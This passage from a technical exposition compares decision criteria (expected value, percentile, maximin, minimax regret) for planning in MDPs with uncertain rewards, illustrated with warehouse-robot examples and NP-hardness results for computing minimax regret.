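A planner with a prior over the reward hypotheses can instead maximise expected value by planning for the average reward function under that prior, but the policy it chooses may lose a lot under a particular hypothesis. In the warehouse, a planner that gives r₁ a probability of 0.1 and r₂ a probability of 0.9 chooses B, which loses 10 if the users want speed.

Like regret, expected value ranks policies the same way after a constant shift in returns under one reward function. Subtracting 1,000 from every policy's return under r₂ lowers all their expected values by the same amount. A planner therefore gets the same ranking whether it averages returns or regrets, but the choice between them can matter when it takes the worst case. Anderson and Zachary show that worst-case cost minimisation is a limit of expected utility as risk aversion grows without bound. In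 that limit, the worst scenario determines the choice however unlikely it is, as long as its probability is not zero.

The prior is again the obstacle. Manski notes in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) that Bayesians have long struggled to say which priors are credible.

The percentile criterion of Delage and Mannor, which *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reviews, also needs a prior, together with a tolerated probability of failure ε. The planner chooses a policy f and a return y to

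maximise y subject to Pr(r·f ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε.

The policy then earns at least y with probability 1 − ε, if the prior is right. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) requires ε to be less than 1/2, which excludes planners who gamble on a good outcome.

Suppose ε is 5% in the warehouse example. If r₂ has a probability of 10%, the planner cannot disregard it and chooses C with y = 3.5, as under maximin. If r₂ has a probability of 3%, the planner can disregard it and chooses A with y = 10, and would do so even if A earned −999 under r₂. Regan and Boutilier describe the criterion as somewhat less pessimistic than maximin but object that it gives no bound on performance.

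The percentile problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method for solving every instance is known or expected. It becomes tractable when the transitions are known and the prior over rewards is Gaussian. The value of a policy f then has a normal distribution with mean r̄·f and variance fᵀΣf, where r̄ is the average reward function and Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards. For ε = 5%, the planner maximises

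r̄·f − 1.645 √(fᵀΣf),

the expected value minus a penalty for uncertainty about it. Standard solvers can handle this problem.

### Do researchers still disagree?

Researchers still disagree about which criterion to use, and the usual choice differs between fields. Recent methods for robust MDPs have mostly maximised worst-case value, according to *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026), which itself uses regret. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reports that regret is the mainstream measure of loss in econometric research on choosing public policies.

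Some researchers choose maximin partly because it is easier to compute. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) rejects minimax regret because a treatment plan's regret depends on the value of every other plan, which rules out the paper's stage-by-stage calculation. It also rejects a subjective prior because it would bring back the kind of assumption the paper's bounds are meant to avoid. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses worst-case welfare for its main analysis and offers regret as an alternative. Under regret, its best unrestricted rule assigns treatment at random whenever the data leave open whether the treatment helps or harms, which a planner may not want.

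Econometricians' main objection to maximin, which goes back to Savage, is that it can make evidence useless. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a policy maker who must judge a new policy from trials in other countries. Because the effect may differ between countries, the new policy might be harmful at home. Under a mild condition, no rule can guarantee more than the status quo does, so keeping the status quo is maximin-optimal whatever the trials find. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) finds that a maximin planner also keeps the status quo whatever the result of a vote, while a regret planner adopts the new policy if the share of people who prefer it exceeds the status quo's average welfare, measured from 0 to 1.

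Critics of maximin object that it can make information worthless. Parmigiani's argument that minimax regret can do the same partly answers them. Montiel Olea and colleagues acknowledge that debate but think the problem matters more for maximin in realistic applications. They find a different problem with minimax regret. When the evidence leaves the effect uncertain enough, infinitely many rules minimise maximum regret, and two of them may recommend different actions from the same data. To break the tie, they propose choosing the rule that randomises least often.

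Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, extend the comparison to planners who are unsure which hypotheses to include. Each hypothesis gets a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs in the set, and the weights need not add up to 1. Dominitz and Manski require that a hypothesis with weight 0 has no effect on the choice, and that a chosen policy that is best for some hypothesis stays chosen if only that hypothesis gains weight. Weighted expected welfare and weighted minimax regret always meet both conditions, but weighted maximin often fails one.

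In the warehouse example, if r₂ has weight 0, all the weighted values under it are 0, so none of the three policies has a lowest weighted value above 0. The maximin planner is then indifferent between all three because of a hypothesis it considers impossible. The weighted regrets under r₂ are also 0, but zero regret means no loss, so r₂ does not affect the choice and minimax regret selects A. Maximin again fails because the zero point is arbitrary. A defender of maximin could answer that multiplying returns by weights is a poor way to extend the criterion, and that the result has little bearing on the unweighted version. Manski wrote or co-wrote several of the works that favour regret, so they are not independent judgements.

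Advocates of regret often call it less conservative than maximin, as do Lutz and colleagues and *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020). An investment example in *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) fits this description. An investor knows only an interval for an asset's average growth. The maximin investor acts as if growth were the value in the interval closest to zero, and so invests nothing if the interval includes zero. The regret investor learns from observed returns, but relies too heavily on the early ones and fails to adapt if growth later changes. (A planner that observes no rewards cannot make this mistake.)

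However, minimax regret can be more cautious than maximising expected value. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) ranks 100 climate policies across 100 models of the climate and economy. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that maximises expected welfare when the models are weighted equally. In this study, emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much produces, on average, roughly four times as much regret as emitting that much too little.

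The focus on the worst case cannot explain the thirty-year gap, though, because the policy with the smallest average regret also reaches zero in 2050. If the planner measured regret in welfare and chose from the same policies, minimising average regret would be the same as maximising average welfare. So at least part of the gap must come from a difference in units or in the available policies. Rennels and colleagues selected the regret policies from their list of 100 but optimised the expected-welfare policy separately.

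## Objections from changing options and changing plans

Regret compares a policy with the best alternative, so unlike worst-case return, it depends on which alternatives are available. Critics object to this dependence both when someone adds an option and when options disappear because the planner has started to act.

### Adding an option that the planner turns down

One objection to minimax regret is that adding an option to the menu, which is decision theorists' term for the list of available options, can change how a planner ranks the old ones. Regret compares each option with the best one on the menu. If a new option beats all the others under one reward hypothesis, it raises their regrets under that hypothesis and may leave their regrets under other hypotheses unchanged. A planner that preferred A to C may then switch to C, even though it turns down the new option. Anyone who thinks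 a rational planner should not switch for this reason has to conclude that minimax regret is not a fully rational way to choose.

Among the warehouse robot's three policies, the fast policy A had the smallest maximum regret. Suppose the robot gets a fourth policy, D, which packs every item in foam before moving it.

| Policy | Value under r₁ (speed) | Value under r₂ (care) | Maximum regret without D | Regret under r₁ with D | Regret under r₂ with D | Maximum regret with D |
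|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| D | 0 | 9 | – | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Adding D raises the best value under r₂ from 4 to 9, so the regrets of the other three options under r₂ all rise by 5. A's maximum regret rises the most, because r₂ was already its witness reward. A planner that considers only deterministic policies therefore switches from A to C, not to D. Yet A beats C by 6.5 if the users want speed, and C beats A by 2.5 if they want care, just as before.

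A planner that may randomise does use D here. Its best policy is to choose A with probability 5/9 and D otherwise, which gives a maximum regret of about 4.44. But randomising does not remove the problem. If D were worth −20 under r₁, the best mixture would exclude D, yet adding D to the options would still change that mixture from two-thirds A and one-third C to one-ninth A and eight-ninths C.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives a similar example. A delivery robot has fallen down some stairs and broken either one cupcake, which the customer will tolerate, or ten. It can carry on, which earns 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. It can go back for fresh cupcakes, which earns 0 in both cases, or open the box and count, which earns 5,001 or −4,999 respectively. Counting has the smallest maximum regret, 4,999. If a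 gamble that pays 20,000 or −20,000 in the same two cases is added, the maximum regret of counting rises to 14,999. The robot then carries on, with a maximum regret of 10,000, rather than taking the gamble, whose maximum regret is 20,000.

Not every new option has this effect. An option that is no better than the best old one under any feasible reward leaves the optimal values, and therefore every old option's regret, unchanged. In an MDP, the planner can test whether a new action matters by recomputing the optimal value at each vertex of the feasible reward set R. Because regret depends on which options are listed, some modelling errors are also harmful. If the engineers list D but the robot cannot perform it, the planner has rejected A because of a policy that was never available.

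### The axioms behind the two criteria

Researchers began to compare decision criteria by their axioms around 1950. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) studies the axioms of several criteria for choosing when nature is the only opponent. Leonid Hurwicz characterised his own criterion in the same period, and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces his axioms to a discussion paper by Herman Chernoff. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) puts later results on regret into one framework and extends one of them to menus that, like the set of occupancy frequencies, contain every random mixture of their options.

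Stoye's theorem, as Halpern and Leung restate it, characterises minimax regret by ten axioms. Six are basic conditions. On every menu, the ranking must be complete and transitive, must not treat all options as equal, must respect an advantage that holds under every hypothesis, and must be continuous in the probabilities of a mixture. It must also rank a random mixture of two equally good options at least as high as either one, which allows for hedging.

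The remaining four axioms are:

- Independence: the ranking stays the same if a lottery replaces every option on the menu, with the same probability, by one and the same fallback.
- A weak menu condition for constant options: other options do not affect the ranking of two options that each have the same value under every hypothesis.
- A weak menu condition for additions: new options do not affect any ranking if they are never strictly best under any hypothesis.
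- Symmetry: roughly, no hypothesis counts for more than another.

Of these ten axioms, maximin violates only independence. It satisfies full menu independence, which implies the two weak menu conditions. To see how it violates independence, suppose that on half of all days a power cut stops the warehouse robot, whichever policy the planner has chosen, and a human team takes over. The team's work is worth 0 under r₁ and 10 under r₂. On average, A is now worth 5 under r₁ and 5.5 under r₂, and C is worth 1.75 and 6.75. The maximin planner preferred C before the power cuts and now prefers A, although nothing has changed on the days when its choice matters. The regret planner's ranking stays the same because every regret is halved.

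| Property | Expected value under a prior | Minimax regret | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking of two options ignores the rest of the menu | Yes | No | Yes |
| The ranking satisfies independence | Yes | Yes | No |
| The planner needs no prior | No | Yes | Yes |

No column contains three yeses because of a theorem by Anscombe and Aumann, which Halpern and Leung use for comparison. If a ranking meets the basic conditions, satisfies independence and does not depend on the menu, then it orders options by expected value under some prior. A planner that does not adopt a prior must therefore violate at least one of these conditions, and a critic who rejects minimax regret for its menu dependence still has to say which of the other conditions to drop.

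### Does menu independence apply when the reward is unknown?

Savage, who credits the menu objection to Chernoff, illustrates it with a customer who learns that the butcher has geese and therefore asks for duck instead of chicken or ham. He accepts that it would be absurd to say such a rule picks the best act, but replies that nobody he knows of claims this. He regards minimax regret as "a sometimes practical rule of thumb" for situations where the idea of a best act is hard to apply. He adds that a rule free of the problem must rank acts in a fixed order. If that order also obeys the sure-thing principle (roughly, that states in which two acts have the same consequences should not affect the choice between them), it practically defines a personal probability.

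Savage's support for the criterion was limited from the start. He found it acceptable mainly when the minimax regret is small compared with what the serious alternatives could lose. A person can then answer a friend who recommends another act on a broker's tip by pointing out how little the cautious choice can lose. But he thought the criterion could not be defended in general. His 1954 example is an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Minimax regret recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to take the bet, while Savage expected his readers to see the bet against obsolescence as a very sound investment. In his 1971 preface to the later edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

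Defenders of regret can also deny that menu dependence is a flaw, arguing that it is just how uncertainty about the reward shows up in choices. Stoye proposes equating perceived ambiguity (uncertainty that the decision-maker does not reduce to a single prior) with exactly these failures of menu independence. Halpern and Leung's generalisation of the criterion fits this reading. It gives each candidate probability distribution a weight and updates the weights as observations arrive. If one stable process generates the observations, the weights concentrate on a single distribution, and the rule approaches expected-value maximisation, which does not depend on the menu.

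This explains where menu dependence comes from but doesn't justify it. The planner learns nothing from D about what the users want, and adding D doesn't change the differences between A and C. If D's existence were informative, for instance because somebody built it after customers complained about breakages, the planner should use that information to narrow R. But adding D would raise A's regret even if D existed by accident.

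The denial is more convincing when shortfalls matter in themselves. Xu's fund manager, whose task is to beat the market, has reason to care about what others could have earned. A warehouse operator who must explain to customers why they did not get the 9 that was possible is in the same position. The denial is also more convincing when the uncertainty represents disagreement between people, as in Savage's example. A banquet committee about to settle on chicken may learn that goose is also available and compromise on duck, and nobody would find that strange. Similarly, if r₁ and r₂ are the wishes of two groups of users, switching from A to C can be a reasonable compromise. In an imprecise-reward MDP, however, exactly one reward hypothesis is true, so Chernoff's objection still mostly holds.

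### When options disappear during a plan

A planner's options can also shrink as it acts. Suppose that at the start the robot can either carry out D or drive to a loading bay where only A, B and C remain possible. The values in the table are totals from the start, and the robot learns nothing on the way about what the users want. The best deterministic plan is to drive to the bay and carry out C, with a maximum regret of 6.5. But a planner that recomputes regret at the bay, using only the remaining options, faces the original three-policy problem and chooses A instead of C.

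Decision theorists call such a planner dynamically inconsistent because it abandons a plan it considered best, although it has learned nothing new. A maximin planner would carry out C as intended, since C's lowest value does not depend on whether D is still available.

The robot ends up with a maximum regret of 8 instead of 6.5, measured against all the options available at the start. A planner that foresaw this would give up as much as 1.5 under either reward to prevent itself from reconsidering. Randomising does not solve the problem. The best randomised plan takes D with probability 4/9 and otherwise drives on to carry out A. But if the robot reaches the bay and recomputes, it chooses C a third of the time, which raises the maximum regret of the whole course of action from 4.44 to 5.65.

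Inconsistency can also guarantee a loss. Suppose the robot can buy a padded tray before it sets off. The tray costs 0.2 and adds 0.5 to the value of C but nothing to the other plans. Buying it and carrying out C is now the best plan, with a value of 3.8 under both rewards and a maximum regret of 6.2. At the bay, the planner recomputes and again selects A. The robot has paid 0.2 for a tray it does not use, so it does worse under every reward hypothesis than if it had gone straight for A.

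Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, explain procrastination in the same way. A student with an exam in two days can study on both days, play and then study, or play on both. In an example that meets their conditions, these plans are worth 0, 2 and 4 respectively if the exam is easy, and 5, 2 and 1 if it is hard. At first, playing and then studying has the smallest maximum regret, 3, compared with 4 for each of the others. After playing on the first day, the student compares only the two plans still available. Studying now has a maximum regret of 2 and playing has 1, so she plays again.

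### Remedies for a planner that may replan

The simplest remedy is to commit to the initial plan. Software can do this easily by computing a policy for the whole task, storing it and carrying it out. Such a planner makes no later choice that could conflict with the first one, so dynamic inconsistency does not arise. But many systems replan as they go, because their model has changed or because they plan only a few steps ahead.

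A replanning system can instead choose among the policies that are still possible but measure regret against all those that were possible at the start. At the loading bay, the planner would still compare A, B and C with the best values of 10 and 9, and would still prefer C. Halpern and Leung prove that, in general, the original plan remains the best choice by this measure if the comparison set stays fixed and the decision-maker learns nothing along the way. Each plan's maximum regret is then fixed, so a plan that has the lowest at the start still has the lowest after some of its competitors have dropped out.

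When transitions are deterministic, the bookkeeping is light. For each vertex vᵢ of R, the planner stores the original optimal value V*(vᵢ) and the discounted return eᵢ that it has earned so far under that reward. After t steps it chooses the continuation g that minimises

the largest, over all i, of V*(vᵢ) − eᵢ − γᵗ vᵢ·g.

Some philosophers and economists, known as consequentialists, consider it irrational to care about options that no longer exist. Halpern and Leung respond with a pair of decision problems that differ only at the first step. The warehouse example gives such a pair, with one robot that has passed up D and another that never had D as an option. Both face the same choice at the bay, but the best initial plan is C for the first robot and A for the second. A planner that considers only the remaining options must make the same choice for both, so it departs from one of the two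 plans.

Remembering D is not enough when chance events occur during the plan. Suppose D was never available, and that the robot will enter the warehouse by the main door with probability 2/3 and by the side door otherwise, with A, B and C possible at both. The door can do the work of a random draw. Using A at the main door and C at the side door has the same maximum regret as the best mixture of the two, about 2.17. Yet a planner that restarts its calculation at the side door prefers A, because 3 is less than 6.5. It then uses A at both doors, and the maximum regret is 3. No option has disappeared, so remembering the old menu doesn't help. The planner would also have to count what it would have done at the main door. (It could repair this case by randomising at each door, but not every case in which the two doors offer different choices.)

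Halpern and Leung give a condition, called rectangularity, under which such reversals do not happen. Roughly, if the decision-maker can hold one belief after one observation and another after a different observation, the combination must also be among its possible beliefs. For the robot, this would mean allowing the users to want speed if it arrives at the side door and care if it arrives at the main door. An imprecise-reward MDP excludes this because a single reward function applies everywhere. Ordinary dynamic programming fails for the same reason. A planner could enlarge R to include such combinations, but then its best deterministic guarantee in the example would be 3 instead of 2.17.

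Maximin also has this second problem. Suppose a robot must use either A or D and is equally likely to arrive at either door. Using A at one door and D at the other guarantees an average of 5, but a maximin planner that plans afresh at the door chooses A each time and guarantees only 1. Halpern and Leung cite a theorem by Epstein and Le Breton that, under minimal assumptions, almost any rule that does not maximise expected value is dynamically inconsistent. Vanishing options are therefore a reason to prefer maximin to minimax regret, but chance events along the way are not.

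Foresight is another remedy. A sophisticated planner works backwards from its later choices and considers only plans that it will carry out. In the warehouse, it sees that it will choose A at the bay, so it avoids the certain loss by not buying the tray. But it still ends up with A and a maximum regret of 8, because it cannot commit to C. It is also unclear which menu of plans it should use to measure regret at the start. Halpern and Leung report that Hayashi, who axiomatised sophisticated regret-based choice, measures regret only against achievable plans. They think that including unachievable plans is equally defensible, and in 2013 they called a full theory of such planning for regret an open problem.

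The planner may also learn about the reward itself, for example when a user answers a question. Committing to a fixed policy then wastes this information. Opocher similarly argues that minimax regret gives a guarantee for a research design chosen in advance, not for the recommendation that a particular sample produces. Once the data rule out the original worst case, the design may no longer be optimal, and Opocher suggests updating the worst case to fit the remaining possibilities.

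A planner can do this safely if the answers are truthful and it keeps the original comparison set. An answer narrows R to a smaller set that still contains the actual reward. The old plan's maximum regret over the smaller set cannot exceed its maximum over R, and a newly computed plan's maximum regret over the smaller set is no higher than the old plan's. Suppose that on the way to the bay the robot asks whether speed makes up at least half of what the users want, meaning that r₁ has a weight of at least 1/2 in the actual reward. If they say yes, A is optimal for every remaining hypothesis, so its maximum regret is zero. If they say no, B has the smallest maximum regret, 5. In both cases the planner does better by switching from C, whose maximum regret would be 6.5 after a yes and 5.5 after a no.

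## Why the problem is hard to compute, and when it is not

A planner can find a maximin policy by solving one linear program, however many vertices the feasible reward set R has. Minimax regret is harder to compute. In general, nobody knows an efficient way to compute even the maximum regret of a given policy.

### What each adversary has to solve

Suppose that R contains every reward function r with Wr ≤ d, where each row of the matrix W and the matching entry of d express one inequality. Once the planner has fixed a policy f, the maximin adversary looks for the reward that makes r·f smallest, which is a linear program. By linear-programming duality, this minimisation has a partner, a maximisation with the same optimal value:

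maximise −d·y subject to Wᵀy = −f and y ≥ 0,

where y has one entry per inequality. The planner is also maximising, over f, so the two problems merge into one:

maximise −d·y subject to f ∈ F, Wᵀy = −f and y ≥ 0.

This program has one variable for each state-action pair and one for each inequality, so its size does not depend on the number of vertices.

The regret adversary maximises V*(r) − r·f, the best value achievable under r minus the value of f. This function is convex in r. Its maximum lies at a vertex, but moving from one vertex to a better neighbour may not lead there. Suppose the cleaning robot stays in the hall with probability 0.1 and moves to the kitchen otherwise, and the rewards for a step of cleaning lie between 0 and 5 in the hall (h) and between 4 and 6 in the kitchen (k). Its regret at the four corners is:

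| | k = 4 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| h = 5 | 13.5 | 0.3 |

An adversary that starts at h = 0 and k = 6, where the regret is 5.3, stops there because both neighbouring corners give lower regret, although the opposite corner gives 13.5. This cannot happen with a linear function, because every corner that is not optimal has a better neighbour. Regan and Boutilier describe the same difficulty in terms of frequencies. The adversary chooses both r and a rival policy g, and the product r·g of these two unknowns makes the problem a non-convex quadratic program.

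Checking every corner is sure to find the worst case, but it is slow. Separate intervals for 50 state-action rewards give 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵, and a computer that solved a million MDPs per second would need about 36 years. The adversary could instead go through the deterministic rival policies. For a fixed rival, it sets each reward to its upper bound where the rival's frequency is higher than the planner's, and to its lower bound elsewhere. If the 50 pairs come from 10 states with 5 actions each, there are only about 10 million rivals, but the data-centre problem with 90 states and 10 actions has 10⁹⁰.

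A problem with 2⁵⁰ corners is not necessarily hard. The maximin problem has the same corners, but it can be solved by duality without listing them. Ruling out a similar shortcut for regret requires a hardness proof.

### Xu and Mannor's theorem

In *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (2009), Xu and Mannor prove that if R is a polytope given by n linear inequalities, then deciding whether the maximum regret of a given policy is at least 1 is NP-complete with respect to |S|, |A| and n. The problem is therefore NP-hard, but a yes is easy to check. Given a reward in R under which the policy's regret is at least 1, anyone can confirm the answer by solving one ordinary MDP.

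The proof starts from integer feasibility, a standard NP-hard problem. Given a matrix H and a vector t, it asks whether some vector x of zeros and ones satisfies Hx ≤ t. Xu and Mannor turn any such question into an MDP. The policy under test takes an action that earns −1 and then nothing more. The alternative is a route through further states, one for each entry of x, and in state i the system chooses between actions aᵢ and bᵢ. Their rewards are uncertain, but R requires that

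- r(aᵢ) lies between −1 and 0
- r(aᵢ) + r(bᵢ) = −1
- Hx ≤ t, where xᵢ = −r(aᵢ).

No reward on the route is positive, so the route earns at most 0 and the tested policy's regret is at most 1. The regret is exactly 1 only if every state on the route has an action with a reward of 0. The two rewards in a state add up to −1, so if one is 0 the other is −1, and xᵢ is 0 or 1. The maximum regret therefore reaches 1 exactly when the integer problem has a solution.

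For example, to test whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 6 add up to 8, we make the third condition 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ = 8 (an equation is a pair of inequalities). The choice x = (1, 1, 0) satisfies it, and the maximum regret is 1. If the target is 7, no selection of the numbers adds up to it. The adversary's best choice is then a fractional one such as (0, 1/5, 1), under which the rival loses at least 1/5 in the second state. If the route visits the three states in turn and rewards are not discounted, the maximum regret is only 0.8. A fast method for computing maximum regret would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which nobody expects to be possible.

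### Separate intervals do not make it easy

The reduction relies on inequalities that tie the rewards of different states together. In ordinary linear programming, minimising maximum regret is hard even when no inequalities link the coefficients of the objective. Averbakh and Lebedev (2005) prove in *On the complexity of minmax regret linear programming* that the problem is strongly NP-hard when each coefficient has its own lower and upper bound. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all the numbers in it are small.

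Planning in an MDP is also a linear program, but a special one, because the frequencies must satisfy the balance equations. Averbakh and Lebedev's theorem covers linear programs in general, so it does not establish that minimax regret is NP-hard for MDPs. A short reduction from max cut, another standard NP-hard problem, establishes this.

Max cut is the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In the corresponding MDP, every node is a starting state, all equally likely, with two actions called left and right. Every link also has its own state, with a reward anywhere between −1 and 1. For a link drawn from node u to node v, going left at u and going right at v each lead to the link's state with the same small probability. All other transitions, including those out of a link's state, lead to a dead end with zero reward.

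The policy being evaluated tosses a fair coin at every node, while a deterministic rival divides the nodes into a left group and a right group. If two linked nodes are in the same group, the rival visits their link's state exactly as often as the coin-tossing policy does, so the reward there does not affect the regret. If they are in different groups, the rival visits the state either twice as often or never. The adversary sets the reward to 1 if the rival visits twice as often and −1 if it never visits, and either choice raises the regret by the same fixed amount. The maximum regret is therefore that amount times the number of links in the largest cut. Finding the largest cut is NP-hard, so computing the maximum regret is too.

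The coin-tossing policy is also a minimax-regret policy in this MDP. Swapping left and right in a policy does not change its maximum regret, because the adversary can reverse the sign of every reward. Averaging a policy with its mirror image cannot raise the maximum regret, and the averaged policy visits each link's state as often as coin tossing does. So the planner can know a minimax-regret policy in advance and still have no efficient way to compute its maximum regret.

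Separate intervals do make it easy to find a policy whose maximum regret is at most twice the smallest possible. The planner sets every reward to the midpoint of its interval and solves the resulting MDP. Mastin and colleagues credit Kasperski and Zieliński with proving this bound for combinatorial problems such as choosing a route, and it also holds for MDPs.

To see why, let c be the midpoint reward and f_c an optimal policy for it. The mirror image of any feasible reward r, r′ = 2c − r, is also feasible. Take any policy f with maximum regret δ, and let g be optimal for r. Then

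r·g − r·f ≤ δ and r′·f_c − r′·f ≤ δ.

Adding the two gives r·g + r′·f_c − 2c·f ≤ 2δ. Because f_c is optimal for c, 2c·f is at most 2c·f_c, which equals r·f_c + r′·f_c. Substituting this leaves r·g − r·f_c ≤ 2δ, so the regret of f_c is at most 2δ under every feasible reward.

In the flat, the midpoints are 2.5 for the hall and 5 for the kitchen, so the robot moves to the kitchen. This choice has a maximum regret of 15, compared with a minimax regret of about 11.7.

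### When a linear program is enough

The problem is easy when the planner has a short explicit list of candidate rewards r₁, …, rₖ and may randomise. It first solves k ordinary MDPs to find the best value V*(rᵢ) for each reward. It then solves

minimise δ subject to f ∈ F and V*(rᵢ) − rᵢ·f ≤ δ for i = 1, …, k.

The best values are now fixed numbers, so every constraint is linear in f and δ. Because regret is largest at a vertex, the same program handles a polytope R if the list contains all its vertices. In the flat, let H and K be the frequencies of cleaning the hall and the kitchen, and D the total frequency of driving. The four corners give the constraints

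- 35 − (4K − D) ≤ δ
- 53 − (6K − D) ≤ δ
- 50 − (5H + 4K − D) ≤ δ
- 53 − (5H + 6K − D) ≤ δ.

Together with the balance equations, they give H ≈ 2.21, K ≈ 7.01, D ≈ 0.78 and δ ≈ 11.7.

The number of vertices of R depends on what is uncertain. If only 10 of the data centre's 900 rewards are unknown and each has an interval, R has 2^10 = 1,024 vertices, which is manageable. The number is also limited if the reward is a weighted sum of a few features with unknown weights. With three weights, each vertex is a point where three of the inequalities hold exactly, so 20 inequalities allow at most 1,140 vertices. R can have few vertices even in many dimensions. For example, if the rewards are non-negative and add up to a known total, R has one vertex per state-action pair.

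The planner can also use a linear program if there are few nondominated policies, meaning policies that are optimal for at least one feasible reward. Suppose it has a list f₁, …, fₜ of all the deterministic ones. The adversary's best rival is always on the list, and some mixture of the listed policies is a minimax-regret policy. The planner therefore only has to choose the weights cⱼ of the mixture. Against one fixed rival fᵢ, the adversary's problem is linear in r, so duality works again. The planner minimises δ subject to

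d·zᵢ ≤ δ, Wᵀzᵢ = fᵢ − Σ cⱼ fⱼ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, t,

with non-negative weights that add up to 1. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) credits Xu and Mannor with this program and adds that listing the nondominated policies remains a challenge.

Randomising also helps in some problems with intervals. Mastin and colleagues study combinatorial problems in which a solution either includes an item or leaves it out, as a route does with a road. If the problem is easy when the costs are known, minimising maximum regret with randomised solutions is easy too, both for intervals and for listed scenarios. This is because a rival route either includes a road or doesn't. Against a planner that uses the road with some probability, the adversary sets the road's cost to its lowest value if the rival uses it and to its highest if not. The adversary can do this separately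 for each road, so finding its best rival is an ordinary shortest-path problem. In the max-cut MDP, by contrast, how often the rival visits a state depends on its actions at two different nodes. Mastin and colleagues also show that allowing general convex sets of costs makes the problem NP-hard again, with or without randomisation.

### Deterministic policies and uncertain dynamics

A short list of possible rewards no longer makes the problem easy if the planner has to use a deterministic policy. For example, a robot carries out three tasks in a row, worth 3, 5 and 6, and can do each one quickly or carefully. The users want either speed on every task or care on every task, and the robot earns a task's worth only by doing it the way they want. The best value is 14 in either case, so the robot's regret is the total worth of the tasks it does the wrong way. The best deterministic policy therefore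 divides the worth as evenly as possible between quick and careful tasks. The best split is 8 and 6, which gives a maximum regret of 8, while tossing a fair coin for each task gives 7.

With many tasks, deciding whether an even split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. Two rewards and fully known dynamics are therefore enough to make planning with deterministic policies hard. The best value is the same under both rewards, so maximin planning is the same problem here, and the hardness is not specific to regret. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the partition problem in a similar way, with two possible transition models, to show that worst-case planning with deterministic policies is NP-hard.

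Lutz and colleagues prove hardness for a finite list of MDPs that may differ in their dynamics as well as rewards, with deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. They reduce from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause is a statement such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₅ is true".

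In the reduction there is one state per variable and one MDP per clause. In each variable's state, the policy picks true or false. If the choice satisfies the clause, the MDP for that clause moves to a goal and pays 1. If not, it moves on to the next variable, and after the last variable it ends in failure. Every clause is satisfiable on its own, so the best value in every MDP is 1. A policy has zero regret in all the MDPs exactly when its choices satisfy all the clauses at once, so deciding whether the minimax regret is zero is as hard as 3-SAT. (This argument treats a late reward as being worth as much as an early one. With a discount factor γ below 1, the reward for reaching the goal from the i-th variable's state would have to be γ^−(i−1).)

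Lutz and colleagues restrict the planner to deterministic policies, but their reduction also applies to randomised ones. A randomised policy has zero regret only if every choice it might draw leads to zero regret, so any one of those choices would solve the puzzle. The case of a short list with randomised policies is therefore easy only when the dynamics are known. If the dynamics vary, the same policy has different occupancy frequencies in each MDP, so no single f can be used in all the constraints.

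The vertex property fails as well. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with a discount factor of 1/2 in which an action fails with an unknown probability x and otherwise leads to a state worth 2. One policy returns to the start after a failure and tries again, while the other gives up. The advantage of trying again is

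x(1 − x)/(4 − x),

which is zero at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1 and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, about 0.54. The adversary's best choice is thus inside the interval and is not even a rational number.

Engelen and colleagues prove that finding a single randomised policy with the smallest maximum regret is both NP-hard and coNP-hard, even if the uncertainty about each state-action pair's transitions is independent of all the others. (A problem is coNP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose no answers are easy to check.)

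### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

Planners usually solve large MDPs by dynamic programming, which works backwards and finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that follow. Regan and Boutilier explain that maximin planning can be split into stages this way but that regret apparently cannot. Splitting the regret calculation lets the adversary choose a new reward at each stage, which gives it too much power.

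Suppose the robot performs two equal tasks and loses 1 each time it works in the wrong style. The same reward function applies to both tasks, so if the robot works quickly on one and carefully on the other, it loses 1 whatever the users want. If it works in the same style both times, it may lose 2, so the mixed plan is better. But an adversary that can choose the reward function again before each task can reward care on the task done quickly and speed on the task done carefully. The mixed plan then also loses 2, and a planner that works backwards rates the two plans equally.

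When each reward has its own separate interval, letting the adversary choose rewards anew at each step does not change the maximin value, because the adversary would set every reward to its lower bound anyway. An adversary that maximizes regret, however, may gain by setting the same reward high when the planner misses out on it and low when the planner depends on it.

### A Bellman equation for regret

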